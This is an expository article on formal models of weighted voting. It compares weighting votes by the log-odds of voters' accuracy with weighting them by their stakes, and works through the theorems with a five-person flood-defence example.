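# Weighting votes by competence or by stakes in formal models of collective decision

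## What are the two ways of weighting votes, and what question does each answer?

In weighted voting, some votes count for more than others. Shareholders vote this way, in proportion to the equity they hold, and so do the member states of the International Monetary Fund. Public elections mostly give every voter the same weight, and many democratic theorists treat equal votes as part of what democracy means. Voting theory nevertheless contains two well-developed arguments for unequal weights, one for giving more weight to voters who are more likely to be right and the other for giving more weight to those who have more to gain or lose.

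Weighting by competence and weighting by stakes can favour different voters, even in ordinary cases. Suppose a town must choose between building a flood embankment along the river and a storage basin upstream, and leaves the choice to five people. Two are engineers who understand rivers but live on high ground, so a flood would do them little harm. The other three live on the flood plain and know less hydrology but have much more to lose. Whose votes should count for more depends on what the town wants the vote to achieve.

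### Weights, quotas and power

Everything that follows concerns a choice between two options. Under *weighted majority rule*, each voter has a fixed weight, and the option whose supporters have the larger total weight wins. Simple majority rule is the special case in which all weights are equal. Doubling every weight changes no outcome, so only the ratios between weights matter.

The *quota* is the share of total weight that an option needs in order to win. In a weighted majority rule, it is more than one half. Some groups set it higher for one of the options, as when a constitutional amendment needs a two-thirds vote. Shapley and Grofman (1984) argue in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* that a group should adjust the quota and leave the individual weights unchanged if one option is more likely from the outset to be correct, or if the group is reluctant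 to adopt it.

Weight also differs from *voting power*, the probability that a voter's vote changes the outcome. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) give an example in which one voter has one vote and three others have two each. An option needs at least four of the seven votes to win. Any two of the two-vote voters reach four without the one-vote voter, and she and one of them reach only three. She has a seventh of the weight but no power. Both arguments for unequal votes lead to formulas for weights, but the power that results depends on who else is in the group.

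### A vote as evidence and a vote as a claim

When an engineer votes for the embankment, she may mean that it will keep more water out of the town. That claim is true or false whoever makes it, and other people can use her vote as evidence, like an instrument reading. Evidence should be weighted by its reliability, so an outside hydrologist with no house in the town could reasonably receive more weight than anybody who lives there.

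A resident who votes for the embankment may instead mean that it is better for her and that the group should count her interests in its favor. Her vote is then a claim, and the natural question is how much she stands to gain or lose. The outside hydrologist has no such claim, however good he is at hydrology.

A ballot looks the same whichever of the two questions the voter is answering. Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989) discuss this in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, in an exchange over Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who held that citizens in an assembly give their opinion on what the common good requires. Rousseau complained that a man who sells his vote answers a different question, because he says that a measure is good for some person or party when he ought to say whether it is good for the state. The name of an option, such as "the embankment", expresses no judgement until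 we know what the voter is affirming about it. Estlund and colleagues note that if some voters are judging the common interest and others the interest of their own faction, the group does not pool anybody's wisdom, because the votes are not about the same thing.

On the evidence reading, the measure of a voter is her *accuracy*, *p*, which is the probability that she picks the correct option on a question with one correct answer for everybody. The literature usually calls this "competence". On the claim reading, the measure is her *stake*, *s*, which is the size of the difference that the choice between the two options makes to her interests, whatever its direction. Someone who would gain four units from the embankment has the same stake as someone who would lose four.

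The definition of stakes leaves out direction, which explains why a group that knows the stakes still has to vote. If stakes included direction, the group could add them up and announce the winner without a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply to this objection that people often know roughly how much a decision matters to somebody without knowing which option she prefers. For example, the town can see from a map which houses lie low, but it may need a ballot to learn which defence their owners want.

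The appropriate measure depends largely on the kind of decision. In a *common-interest decision*, the same option is better for everyone, and voters disagree only about which one it is. The choice of flood defence is a common-interest decision if one defence simply holds back more water from the whole town. The residents' larger stakes then give everybody more reason to care about getting the answer right, but they don't affect which answer is right. In a *divergent-interest decision*, some people are better off with one option and others with the other, as when an embankment protects one neighbourhood by pushing water towards another. There is then no single fact about which defence is "better for us", at least until somebody says how to add one person's loss to another's gain.

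Votes can also be evidence about private facts. A resident may be wrong about which defence would serve her own interests. Her *own-interest accuracy*, *q*, is the probability that she picks the option that is in fact better for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) covers this sort of voting, in which each voter tries to track a truth about herself and the group hopes that something good for the collective emerges. The collectively correct option can be defined as the one that is better for most people. The entry's objection is that this standard considers only how many people an option suits, when it may also matter how strongly it suits them, which is a question of their stakes.

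In actual elections, it is often unclear which question voters are answering. A voter in a presidential election might be judging who would best promote the public good, or helping to establish who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an ambiguity in the decision problem that must be resolved before "correct" has a definite meaning. Some theorists think one reading should apply in every case. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*, quotes Joshua Cohen's influential 1986 definition, on which an epistemic interpretation of voting requires a standard of correctness independent of the vote, and votes that express beliefs about that standard rather than personal preferences. David Estlund goes further in *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting*, where he rejects six ways of understanding votes as preferences.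 He specifies that an interpretation of voting is neither a description of how people behave at the polls nor advice on how they ought to behave. For example, one can take the evidence reading as the right model of a jury while knowing that some jurors vote only to finish sooner.

### Condorcet's theorem and weights for accuracy

The mathematics of votes as evidence begins with the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published his jury theorem in 1785. In its classical form the theorem concerns an odd number *N* of voters who decide by simple majority between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that

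- every voter has the same accuracy *p*;
- the voters are right or wrong independently, so that learning that one of them is right tells you nothing about whether another is;
- before the vote, each option is equally likely to be the correct one.

The probability that the majority is right is then the probability that at least *m* = (*N* + 1)/2 voters are right:

P(*N*) = Σ C(*N*, *h*) · *p*^*h* · (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *h*), with *h* running from *m* to *N*,

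where C(*N*, *h*) is the number of ways to choose *h* voters out of *N*. If *p* is above one half (and below 1), P(*N*) rises as the group grows and approaches 1. If *p* is below one half, P(*N*) falls towards 0. At exactly one half it stays there.

If three voters each have accuracy 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. Shapley and Grofman report that this rises to 0.710 with seven such voters. At an accuracy of 0.8, the probability rises faster, to 0.896 with three voters and 0.993 with thirteen. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes in a very large group will almost certainly be close to *p*, and that share is a majority if *p* is above one half.

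Condorcet was less optimistic about this than many of his later readers. He saw that voters can do worse than a coin toss, and thought that prejudice must be the cause when they do. He also expected large assemblies to contain many such voters, as passages quoted by Estlund and colleagues show. For such an assembly, the theorem is an argument against adding members.

Independence is also a strong assumption. If all five people in the flood case read the same misleading consultant's report, they will tend to make the same mistake, even if they never speak to each other. For reasons like this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the conclusion that huge groups are infallible as untenable, but says that better premises can support the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

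Condorcet's theorem mostly dropped out of sight after his death, until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered his work and discussed it in a book of 1958. Much of the research that followed kept to one person, one vote. But if voters differ in accuracy, why count them equally? Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, took up the problem for people with identical objectives and different abilities to identify the right course of action. One of their examples is a firm whose management consists of the heads of production, marketing and personnel. Shapley and Grofman reached the same answer independently. Under Condorcet's assumptions, minus the one that all voters are equally accurate, the rule most likely to find the correct option is a weighted majority rule in which each voter's weight is proportional to

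*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The fraction inside the logarithm is the voter's odds of being right. Someone with accuracy 0.75 is right three times for every time she is wrong, so her odds are 3 and her *log-odds weight* is about 1.10. Someone who votes by flipping a coin has odds of 1 and a weight of zero, because her vote carries no information. Someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so her vote for the embankment counts in favour of the basin. The formula uses logarithms because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The formula isn't specific to politics. Shapley and Grofman learned after proving it that engineers already knew the mathematics from work on pattern recognition and automata.

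To use the formula, one needs to know *p*. Sometimes one can estimate it from a track record, such as many past predictions about the price of gold. Without one, Shapley and Grofman suggest that experts could rate one another and combine the ratings. They say their models do not cover cases in which people's preferences diverge so far that they could not agree even in principle on the criteria for the choice. But they add that many apparent disagreements about ends are disagreements about consequences, so the theorem would still apply to a fair number of political questions. *Small Panels of Experts in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, also by Nitzan and Paroush, makes the same restriction by defining a "correct choice" as the alternative that best suits a purpose the experts share.

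### Power in proportion to stakes

The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey start from the view that votes are claims. Their principle is "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." They define a person's stake as the difference a decision makes to her interests, meaning broadly how well her life goes, and measuring it requires a theory of justice. A stake in this sense is not a sum of money or a strength of feeling, so being very upset about the embankment does not by itself entitle anyone to a larger vote.

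They argue for replacing equality of power with this principle, in large part because it makes better sense of existing practice. Towns decide town matters, as one would expect if power should follow stakes. If democracy required equal power for everyone, they argue, every important decision should go to all the citizens of the world. People with no stake in a decision get no formal say in it. On a matter that affects only one person, such as what she believes, she alone should decide, so some basic liberties follow from the same principle as voting rights. Equal votes in a national election remain acceptable because citizens' stakes in it are roughly equal.

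Brighouse and Fleurbaey base the principle partly on respect for persons and their autonomy. They also prove a theorem that if everybody votes for what is actually in her interest, weights equal to stakes select the option with the greater total of interests, on a measure that can count gains to the worse-off for more. A *stake weight* is a weight proportional to *s*. They respond to the case of the small voter without any power by saying that the theorem concerns weights, that the gap between weight and power matters little in large electorates, and that they mean proportionality as a guideline rather than an exact mathematical requirement.

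Brighouse and Fleurbaey considered giving weight to competence as well and rejected it. John Stuart Mill had proposed in the nineteenth century that educated people should have several votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey object that knowing more does not confer a right to represent other people's interests. In a footnote, however, they say it may be acceptable for the better informed to have more power in groups whose members have the same interests and differ only in information or competence. The two literatures therefore conflict less directly than their formulas suggest, because Shapley and Grofman set aside divergent preferences, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that competence may count where interests coincide. In a real decision, it is rarely clear whether people differ in their interests or only in information or competence. The residents may think that the embankment threatens them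 in particular, while the engineers think that the residents have misread the maps.

### The five voters and their weights

In the flood case, each engineer has an accuracy of 0.9 and a stake of 1, and each resident has an accuracy of 0.6 and a stake of 4. The accuracies come from a five-person group that Shapley and Grofman use as an illustration. The stakes are invented and their unit is arbitrary, so a stake of 4 means only that the choice affects a resident's interests four times as much as an engineer's.

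| Voter | Accuracy *p* | Stake *s* | Log-odds weight | Stake weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the two engineers | 0.9 | 1 | 2.20 | 1 |
| Each of the three residents | 0.6 | 4 | 0.41 | 4 |

The log-odds weights for accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 are ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, the values Estlund and colleagues give. Shapley and Grofman give 0.9542 and 0.1761, which are base-10 logarithms mislabeled as natural logarithms. The error is harmless because changing the base multiplies every weight by the same number.

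An engineer's 0.9 and a resident's 0.6 are their chances of being right about a question that has the same answer for all five people, such as which defence will hold back more water from the town. Neither is the chance of knowing what would be good for a particular resident. A resident's chance of knowing what would be good for herself is *q*, which the table does not give. It might be much higher than 0.6 if she cares about the view from her garden. It might be no higher if her interest is in staying dry and she has to work out which defence would do that.

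## What does weighting by the log-odds of accuracy maximize?

Log-odds weights give the group the highest probability of picking the correct option under any rule for turning votes into a decision, including rules that use no weights. Like Condorcet's theorem, the result assumes that one option is correct for everybody, that voters are independent, and that the options are equally likely to be correct before the vote. It also assumes that the group knows each voter's accuracy and that this accuracy is the same whichever option is correct.

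A common additional assumption is that the two possible mistakes are equally bad. The proof doesn't need this, but if one mistake is much worse than the other, the group has little reason to care only about how often it is right.

### From votes to odds

Suppose both engineers vote for the embankment and all three residents vote for the basin. If the embankment is the better defence, the engineers are right and the residents are wrong, which has probability 0.9² × 0.4³ ≈ 0.0518. If the basin is better, the engineers are wrong and the residents are right, which has probability 0.1² × 0.6³ ≈ 0.0022. So these votes are 24 times as probable if the embankment is better. The options were equally likely to be better beforehand, so the odds are now 24 to 1 in favour of the embankment, a probability of 0.96. The group should build it, although three of its five members voted against it.

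The general derivation follows the same steps. Let *A* be the set of people who vote for the embankment and *B* the set who vote for the basin. Independence allows us to multiply the individual probabilities:

P(votes | embankment correct) = ∏ *p*ᵢ over *A* × ∏ (1 − *p*ᵢ) over *B*

P(votes | basin correct) = ∏ (1 − *p*ᵢ) over *A* × ∏ *p*ᵢ over *B*

Dividing the first line by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

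∏ [*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)] over *A* ÷ ∏ [*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)] over *B*

By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the vote are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The odds before it were even, so the ratio is the answer. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

ln(odds that the embankment is correct) = Σ *w*ᵢ over *A* − Σ *w*ᵢ over *B*, where *w*ᵢ = ln(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)).

The right-hand side is positive exactly when the embankment's supporters have the larger total weight. In the example it is 2 × 2.197 − 3 × 0.405 ≈ 3.18, which is ln 24.

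This shows that the weighted majority always backs the option that is more probably correct given the votes cast, so no other rule is right more often. Five people can vote in 32 patterns, and a decision rule lists which option to choose for each one. Each choice can be made separately, so the best rule chooses the more probable option for every pattern. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that the same rule is called "naive Bayes" in machine learning, and that it follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests.

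### What the weights do in small groups

Shapley and Grofman compare three rules for a group with the accuracies of the flood case.

| Rule | Probability of a correct choice |
| --- | --- |
| One of the two best members decides alone | 0.900 |
| Simple majority | 0.877 |
| Log-odds weights | 0.927 |

Under log-odds weights, the engineers have 2.20 each and the three residents have 1.22 between them. If the engineers agree, they win. If they disagree, their votes cancel and the majority of the residents decides. The engineers are both right with probability 0.81 and split with probability 0.18, and three residents reach the right majority with probability 0.648, so the total is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 ≈ 0.927. The residents improve on a lone engineer even though each of them is much less reliable, because they decide only when the engineers have cancelled out. (Stake weights would let any two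 residents outvote everybody else, which brings the figure down to 0.648.)

Simple majority does worse than one engineer, which may be surprising given Condorcet's theorem. It differs from the log-odds rule only when the engineers agree and all three residents oppose them. The probability that this split occurs and the engineers are right is 0.052, and the probability that it occurs and the residents are right is 0.002. The difference accounts for the whole gap between the log-odds rule's accuracy of 0.927 and simple majority's 0.877.

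The optimal rule can also give one member all the power, or give every member equal power. Shapley and Grofman's next example is a committee of three with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. In natural logarithms, their weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85 (the paper prints base-10 values here too). The most accurate member outweighs the other two together, so the optimal rule makes her a dictator, and the committee is right with probability 0.70, compared with 0.673 under simple majority. If the weakest member's accuracy rises to 0.65, that member's weight becomes 0.62. Any two members then outweigh the third, so simple majority is optimal, and the committee is right with probability 0.719.

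When the first member's accuracy rises past about 0.61, another member stops being a dictator. The weights change smoothly as accuracy improves, but the list of winning coalitions changes abruptly at this threshold, where the old and new rules are equally accurate.

For the same reason, a particular group rarely needs exact weights. In the flood case, the two engineers have to outweigh the three residents, so any ratio of an engineer's weight to a resident's above 1.5 produces the same winner in all 32 patterns as the log-odds ratio of about 5.4. One set of weights that Shapley and Grofman list for this group even gives 0.32 to one engineer and 0.20 to the other, although the two are equally accurate. The best rule would also stay the same if the residents' accuracy were anywhere from just above 0.5 to about 0.81.

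The log-odds formula is the only one, up to a common scaling factor, that is always optimal and lets the group set each member's weight without considering who else is voting. An engineer with accuracy 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20 in any committee. Her power still depends on who else is voting. With two residents she would be a dictator, and with a single colleague of accuracy 0.95 she would have no power.

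### Where the costs of a mistake enter

So far nothing in the calculation refers to what anyone stands to lose. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, replace the probability of being right with the expected payoff, and also drop the assumption that the options are equally likely at the start. Let π be the probability, before the vote, that the embankment is correct. Let *b*(E) be what the group gains by choosing correctly when the embankment is correct, and *b*(B) what it gains by choosing correctly when the basin is. The group maximizes its expected payoff if it builds the embankment whenever

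Σ *w*ᵢ over *A* − Σ *w*ᵢ over *B* + ln(π / (1 − π)) + ln(*b*(E) / *b*(B)) > 0.

The proof is the one above with two more factors in the product. The weights *w*ᵢ are unchanged, and the two new terms don't mention any voter. Their effect is to move the quota. If *W* is the total weight of all voters, the embankment needs more than this share of it:

quota = 1/2 − [ln(π / (1 − π)) + ln(*b*(E) / *b*(B))] / 2*W*.

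Suppose the options are equally likely, but an embankment built in error would do more damage than a basin built in error, perhaps because embankments fail suddenly. The total weight in the flood case is 5.61, which gives these quotas:

| Cost of a mistaken embankment relative to a mistaken basin | Quota for the embankment | Votes it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% | Both engineers, or one engineer and two residents |
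| 2 times | 56% | Both engineers, or one engineer and all three residents |
| 10 times | 71% | Both engineers |
| 50 times | 85% | Both engineers and one resident |
| 300 times | Over 100% | No votes are enough |

At a ratio of ten, the residents still hold about a fifth of the weight, but their votes can't change the outcome. At fifty, they can change it again, because the engineers alone no longer provide enough evidence. Above about 273, the town should build the basin without a vote. Nitzan and Paroush have corollaries for both the case where the least skilled advisers have no influence under the best rule and the case where nobody does. They also note that the two adjustments can cancel. If a mistaken embankment is ten times as harmful but the odds beforehand are ten to one that the embankment is correct, the quota returns to one half.

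In a common-interest decision, stakes affect only the quota, and only if the group's total loss is larger for one mistake than for the other. Suppose each resident loses 4 and each engineer loses 1 if the group chooses the wrong defence, whichever defence it is. If the group adds up its members' losses, the total is 14 for either mistake. The ratio of the totals is 1, its logarithm is zero and the quota stays at one half. Multiplying the residents' losses by a hundred would make the decision far more important without changing how the group should make it. When the totals do differ, the quota shifts for everyone, and a resident still gets no extra weight for having more to lose.

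A further generalization allows a voter's accuracy to depend on which option is correct. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan derived the general rule in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997), and Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove a version of it in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (2007). Each voter has two accuracies, one for each option that could be correct, and her weight is proportional to the sum of their log-odds. The quota accounts for any difference between the two accuracies.

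For example, an engineer who likes embankments might vote correctly 95% of the time when an embankment is the better choice, but only 80% of the time when a basin is. Her vote for an embankment multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Her vote for a basin is stronger evidence because it goes against her inclination, and it multiplies the odds in the basin's favour by 0.80/0.05, or 16.

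### Weights without agreed costs or priors

Dietrich shows in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* that a town can settle the weights even if it cannot agree on how much worse one mistake is than the other, or on what anyone should have believed before the vote. He starts from a condition he calls Epistemic Monotonicity. If the group would build the embankment given one pattern of votes, it must also build it given any other pattern that makes the embankment at least as likely to be the right choice.

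This condition does not depend on the prior probability, even though it compares how probable the embankment is after two different votes. The odds after a vote are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so a different prior multiplies the odds for every pattern by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the patterns unchanged. A rule that satisfies the condition must therefore have a cutoff somewhere in that ranking. If the votes are independent, the likelihood ratio is a product and its logarithm is a sum, which gives the log-odds weights again. The condition does not determine the cutoff, but a group that agrees on priors and payoffs can calculate it.

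Simple majority fails this test in the flood case. It rejects the embankment when both engineers support it and all three residents oppose it, even though the embankment then has a 0.96 probability of being correct (starting from even odds). It accepts the embankment on the votes of one engineer and two residents, when the probability is only 0.6. No view about costs or priors can justify both decisions, because the first set of votes meets any standard of evidence that the second meets.

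Dietrich also lets people report probabilities instead of votes. If each person reports a probability *x* that the embankment is correct, the group can add up the values of ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)) without estimating anyone's accuracy. This requires an assumption he calls Calibration, which means that when a person reports 0.7, the embankment is correct with probability 0.7. Overconfident people and liars don't satisfy it.

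The group also has to avoid counting shared evidence several times. Suppose all five members know the same facts, which make the embankment 80% likely, and nothing else. Each reports 0.8. Adding up their log-odds would give odds of 1,024 to 1, although they have only one body of evidence. Dietrich's cutoff corrects for this by removing four of the five copies, which leaves odds of 4 to 1.

### When voters make the same mistakes

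Dietrich calls independence "quite radical", and it is probably the least realistic of the assumptions, since it fails whenever the voters' evidence overlaps.

Suppose both engineers rely on one consultant's report and always vote alike. Their agreement then provides odds of 9 to 1, rather than the 81 to 1 that two independent engineers would provide. In the flood case the engineers should still win, because three unanimous residents provide only about 3.4 to 1. But if the residents' accuracy were 0.7, three who agreed would provide about 12.7 to 1 and should overrule the engineers. A group that treated the engineers as independent would still side with them, because it would count their agreement as 81 to 1.

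For cases like this, Shapley and Grofman propose dividing the voters into blocs, so that judgments correlate within a bloc but not between blocs. They then find the best rule inside each bloc, calculate how accurate the bloc is under that rule, and treat it as one voter with the corresponding log-odds weight. The two engineers become a single voter with a weight of 2.20. Shapley and Grofman expect this to be a very good approximation even if there is a small correlation between blocs.

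Correlation can also be negative, and then weighted voting may be the wrong kind of rule. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, an opponent has enough money to bribe or deceive one of three voters. Exactly one voter is therefore certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which. Each of the other two is right with probability *r*, independently. All three can never be right together, so a unanimous group must be wrong.

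If *r* = 0.9, each voter has an overall accuracy of 0.6. A majority is then right with probability 0.81, compared with 0.648 for three independent voters of the same accuracy. But the group can reach 0.82 by following a two-to-one majority and doing the opposite of a unanimous vote. Weighted voting cannot reproduce that rule, because the side with more total weight always wins. Shapley and Grofman prove that when all voters are interchangeable, weighted voting is optimal only if a majority of each possible size is at least as likely to be right as wrong.

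They then put nine voters into three such districts, each with its own bribed or deceived member. A simple majority of the nine is right with probability 0.886. Taking a majority in each district and then a majority of the districts raises this to 0.905, which no assignment of weights to the nine individuals can match. At a lower accuracy of 0.5, a single district is right with probability 0.562, compared with 0.534 for a simple majority of all nine.

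The bribery story is contrived, but the mathematical point holds more widely. The derivation needs the probability of the whole pattern of votes, and independence reduces that to one number per person. Dietrich's more basic result, that the group should have a cutoff for the likelihood ratio, holds without independence. However, five voters can produce 32 patterns, so the group would need 31 probabilities for each of the two possible truths. That makes 62 numbers instead of five accuracies, and hardly any group will have the records to estimate them.

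### When the group has to estimate accuracy

Even five numbers can be hard to get. Shapley and Grofman mention a shortcut from a 1982 paper by Grofman, Owen and Feld, who found that under reasonable assumptions, the share of past questions on which a voter agreed with the majority closely approximates her log-odds weight. This method requires no answer key, but it relies on the majority usually being right. If most voters share a misconception, it will give more weight to the people who share it.

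If there is an answer key, the simplest way to estimate accuracy is to count the share of past questions each voter got right. Suppose both engineers have a true accuracy of 0.9, but over twenty past questions one got 18 right and the other 19. Putting these shares into the formula gives weights of 2.20 and 2.94. When the engineers disagree, the one with the luckier record outweighs the other by 0.75, and a two-to-one majority of residents (net weight 0.41) can no longer decide the outcome. The probability of a correct decision falls only from 0.927 to 0.914. A perfect score is a bigger problem because it gives an infinite weight, and an engineer with accuracy 0.9 gets all twenty questions right about 12% of the time.

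Berend and Kontorovich study this problem in detail. They first assume that the accuracies are known, and define a quantity they call the committee potential:

Φ = Σ (*p*ᵢ − 1/2) · ln(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)).

The probability of a wrong decision under the optimal rule is at most exp(−Φ/2), and it has a lower bound that also shrinks exponentially with Φ. So a committee becomes reliable exactly when its potential, Φ, becomes large, whether through a few excellent members or many mediocre ones. The bounds are more useful for large committees than for small ones. In the flood case, Φ is about 1.88 and the bounds place the probability of error between 0.00007 and 0.39, while the true value is 0.073.

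For unknown accuracies, they consider three ways of turning a record of *k* right answers out of *m* into a weight:

- the plug-in weight, which puts *k*/*m* into the log-odds formula;
- the linear weight, *k*/*m* − 1/2, which is never infinite but makes too little of a really outstanding expert;
- the Bayesian weight, ln((α + *k*) / (β + *m* − *k*)), where α and β describe what the group believed about the voter's accuracy before seeing her record.

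A voter with twenty right answers out of twenty gets a Bayesian weight of ln 21, about 3.04, when α = β = 1, a prior that treats every accuracy as equally likely. Berend and Kontorovich prove that the Bayesian weight is optimal if the prior is correct. Without a prior, no way of using the records is best for every set of accuracies.

They also simulated committees of five. In one experiment, they chose the accuracies least favorable to the linear rule. It still did better than the plug-in rule until the records reached about 13 past answers per person. In another experiment, they drew the accuracies at random, and the linear rule did better until about 60 answers per person. The Bayesian rule was the best of the three throughout that second experiment, as expected when its prior is correct.

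The theoretical guarantees require much longer records. To be 95% sure that all five plug-in weights in the flood case are within 0.5 of their true values, the sufficient condition requires more than 5,000 past answers from each engineer. That is a worst-case figure, and the simulations suggest that a group can manage with far fewer. I think the linear weight is a sensible default for a group with short records and no prior it trusts. In the flood case, it gives each engineer 0.4 and each resident 0.1, which leads to the same decisions as the log-odds weights.

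In a very large electorate, even cruder weights can work. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, gives each voter a weight between one and an upper limit. These weights track accuracy with random error. If the association with accuracy is strong enough relative to the error, and some fraction of voters are better than a coin toss, the probability of a correct decision approaches 1 as the electorate grows, even if the average voter is worse than a coin toss. This result concerns the limit, so it does not show that such weights work well in a small group, such as a committee of five.

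He avoids negative weights because voters would probably reject them. People who are usually wrong are also unlikely to reverse their own votes, because they would first have to recognize that they are usually wrong, and people tend to overestimate how often they are right.

*An application of simple majority rule to a group* (2023) offers a justification for simple majority rule, which gives every vote equal weight, in committees with an even number of members who differ in skill and lack common knowledge of one another's competence.

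### Do voters have a reason to be honest?

The derivation treats each vote as the voter's honest opinion. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that whether this is a safe assumption depends on the voting rule, even if everybody wants the correct option to win. For example, a committee of two might have one member who is always right and one who is sometimes wrong, with equal votes and the embankment winning ties. The fallible member then does best to vote for the basin even when she believes the embankment is correct, because this leaves the decision to her colleague.

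Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that the problem disappears with optimal weights and the optimal quota. Honest voting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no voter can improve the group's decision by changing her strategy alone. Voters can't improve it by coordinating either, because any strategies they use give the same result as honest voting under some other rule, and no rule is better for honest votes than the optimal one.

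When votes are equal, people can sometimes do better by coordinating. If two of the residents in the flood case agree to vote on opposite sides every time, they cancel each other out and leave the decision to the engineers and the third resident. This raises the probability of a correct choice from 0.877 to 0.918. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich have a similar example with two members of accuracy 0.65, three of accuracy 0.8 and a prior of 0.6 for one option. The optimal weighted rule achieves 0.902, and simple majority with honest voting achieves 0.890. If the two weaker members cancel each other out, simple majority reaches 0.896. If they can abstain strategically, it matches the weighted rule's 0.902, because a member who votes on one opinion and abstains on the other has, in effect, half a vote.

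All of this assumes that the voters want the same thing. A resident who believes that the embankment would protect the town but ruin her own house has a reason to vote against it, even if the votes are weighted optimally.

Honest voters may also differ in how hard they work. The log-odds formula takes accuracy as given, but voters can often become more accurate by studying the question, and those with little influence have little reason to study it. Takagi (2018), in *Weighted Voting and Information Acquisition in Committees*, models voters who have the same interests and the same ability. If getting information takes no effort, equal weights are best, as the log-odds formula implies. If it takes effort, unequal weights can make the group more accurate, because voters with more weight work harder to find the answer and so become more accurate themselves.

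## What does weighting by stakes maximize?

Weighting votes by stakes selects the option with the larger total of interests in its favor, provided that each person votes for the option that better serves her own. Unlike the log-odds result, this result doesn't assume that votes are independent or require an estimate of how often anyone is right.

Suppose the two flood defences protect different parts of the town. Two of the residents would be better off with the embankment, and the other resident and both engineers would be better off with the basin. The basin wins under simple majority by three votes to two. But its supporters have stakes of 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 6, and the embankment's supporters have stakes that add up to 8. The embankment therefore wins when votes are weighted by stakes, and the total of the five people's interests is higher by 2 than it would be with the basin.

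### The theorem and its proof

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general version. Let *I*ᵢ(*x*) measure how well person *i*'s interests fare under option *x*. Let *f* be a concave function, which means that each further unit of interest adds less than the one before. It must also be increasing, which they leave implicit. The *prioritarian sum* for option *x* is

*V*(*x*) = Σ *f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)).

Because *f* is concave, the same gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. If *f* is a straight line, *V* is the ordinary utilitarian total.

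In a vote between *x* and *y*, person *i* receives the weight

*w*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) = |*f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*))|.

By the theorem, if everyone votes in her own interest and the group resets the weights for each pair of options, weighted majority rule ranks the options in the same order as *V*.

To prove it, take the total weight of the people who are better off with *x* and subtract the total weight of those who are better off with *y*. Each person in the first group contributes *f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*)), which is positive. Each person in the second group has the weight *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)), and subtracting it is the same as adding *f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*)). So everybody contributes the same expression, and

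weight for *x* − weight for *y* = Σ [*f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*))] = *V*(*x*) − *V*(*y*).

Option *x* therefore wins exactly when *V*(*x*) is larger. The margin of victory also equals the difference between the two sums.

The choice of *f* can change the winner. Let *f* be the square root, and suppose the embankment would raise a poor resident from 1 to 4 and lower a comfortable one from 22 to 16. The comfortable resident loses twice as much as the poor one gains. But on the transformed scale, the poor resident's stake is 2 − 1 = 1 and the comfortable resident's is about 4.69 − 4 = 0.69, so the embankment wins if only these two vote.

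### Why no cycle can arise

Simple majority rule can produce a cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Suppose the town must put a pumping station at one of three sites, North, Mill or South, and the choice affects only Ada, Ben and Cora. The table gives their interests, already transformed by *f*.

| | North | Mill | South |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
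| Ada | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Cora | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 14 | 10 |

Here is how each pair of sites fares under three rules.

| Pair | Simple majority | Stake weights set for the pair | One fixed weight each (9, 6 and 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North or Mill | North (Ada and Cora) | Mill, 6 to 3 | North, 14 to 6 |
| Mill or South | Mill (Ada and Ben) | Mill, 9 to 5 | Mill, 15 to 5 |
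| South or North | South (Ben and Cora) | North, 9 to 8 | South, 11 to 9 |

Simple majority produces a cycle. Stake weights rank the options by their totals, with Mill first, North second and South third. Mill beats North by 3 and North beats South by 1, so Mill must beat South by 4. Stake weights cannot produce a cycle, because the three differences between totals would all have to be positive and still add up to zero.

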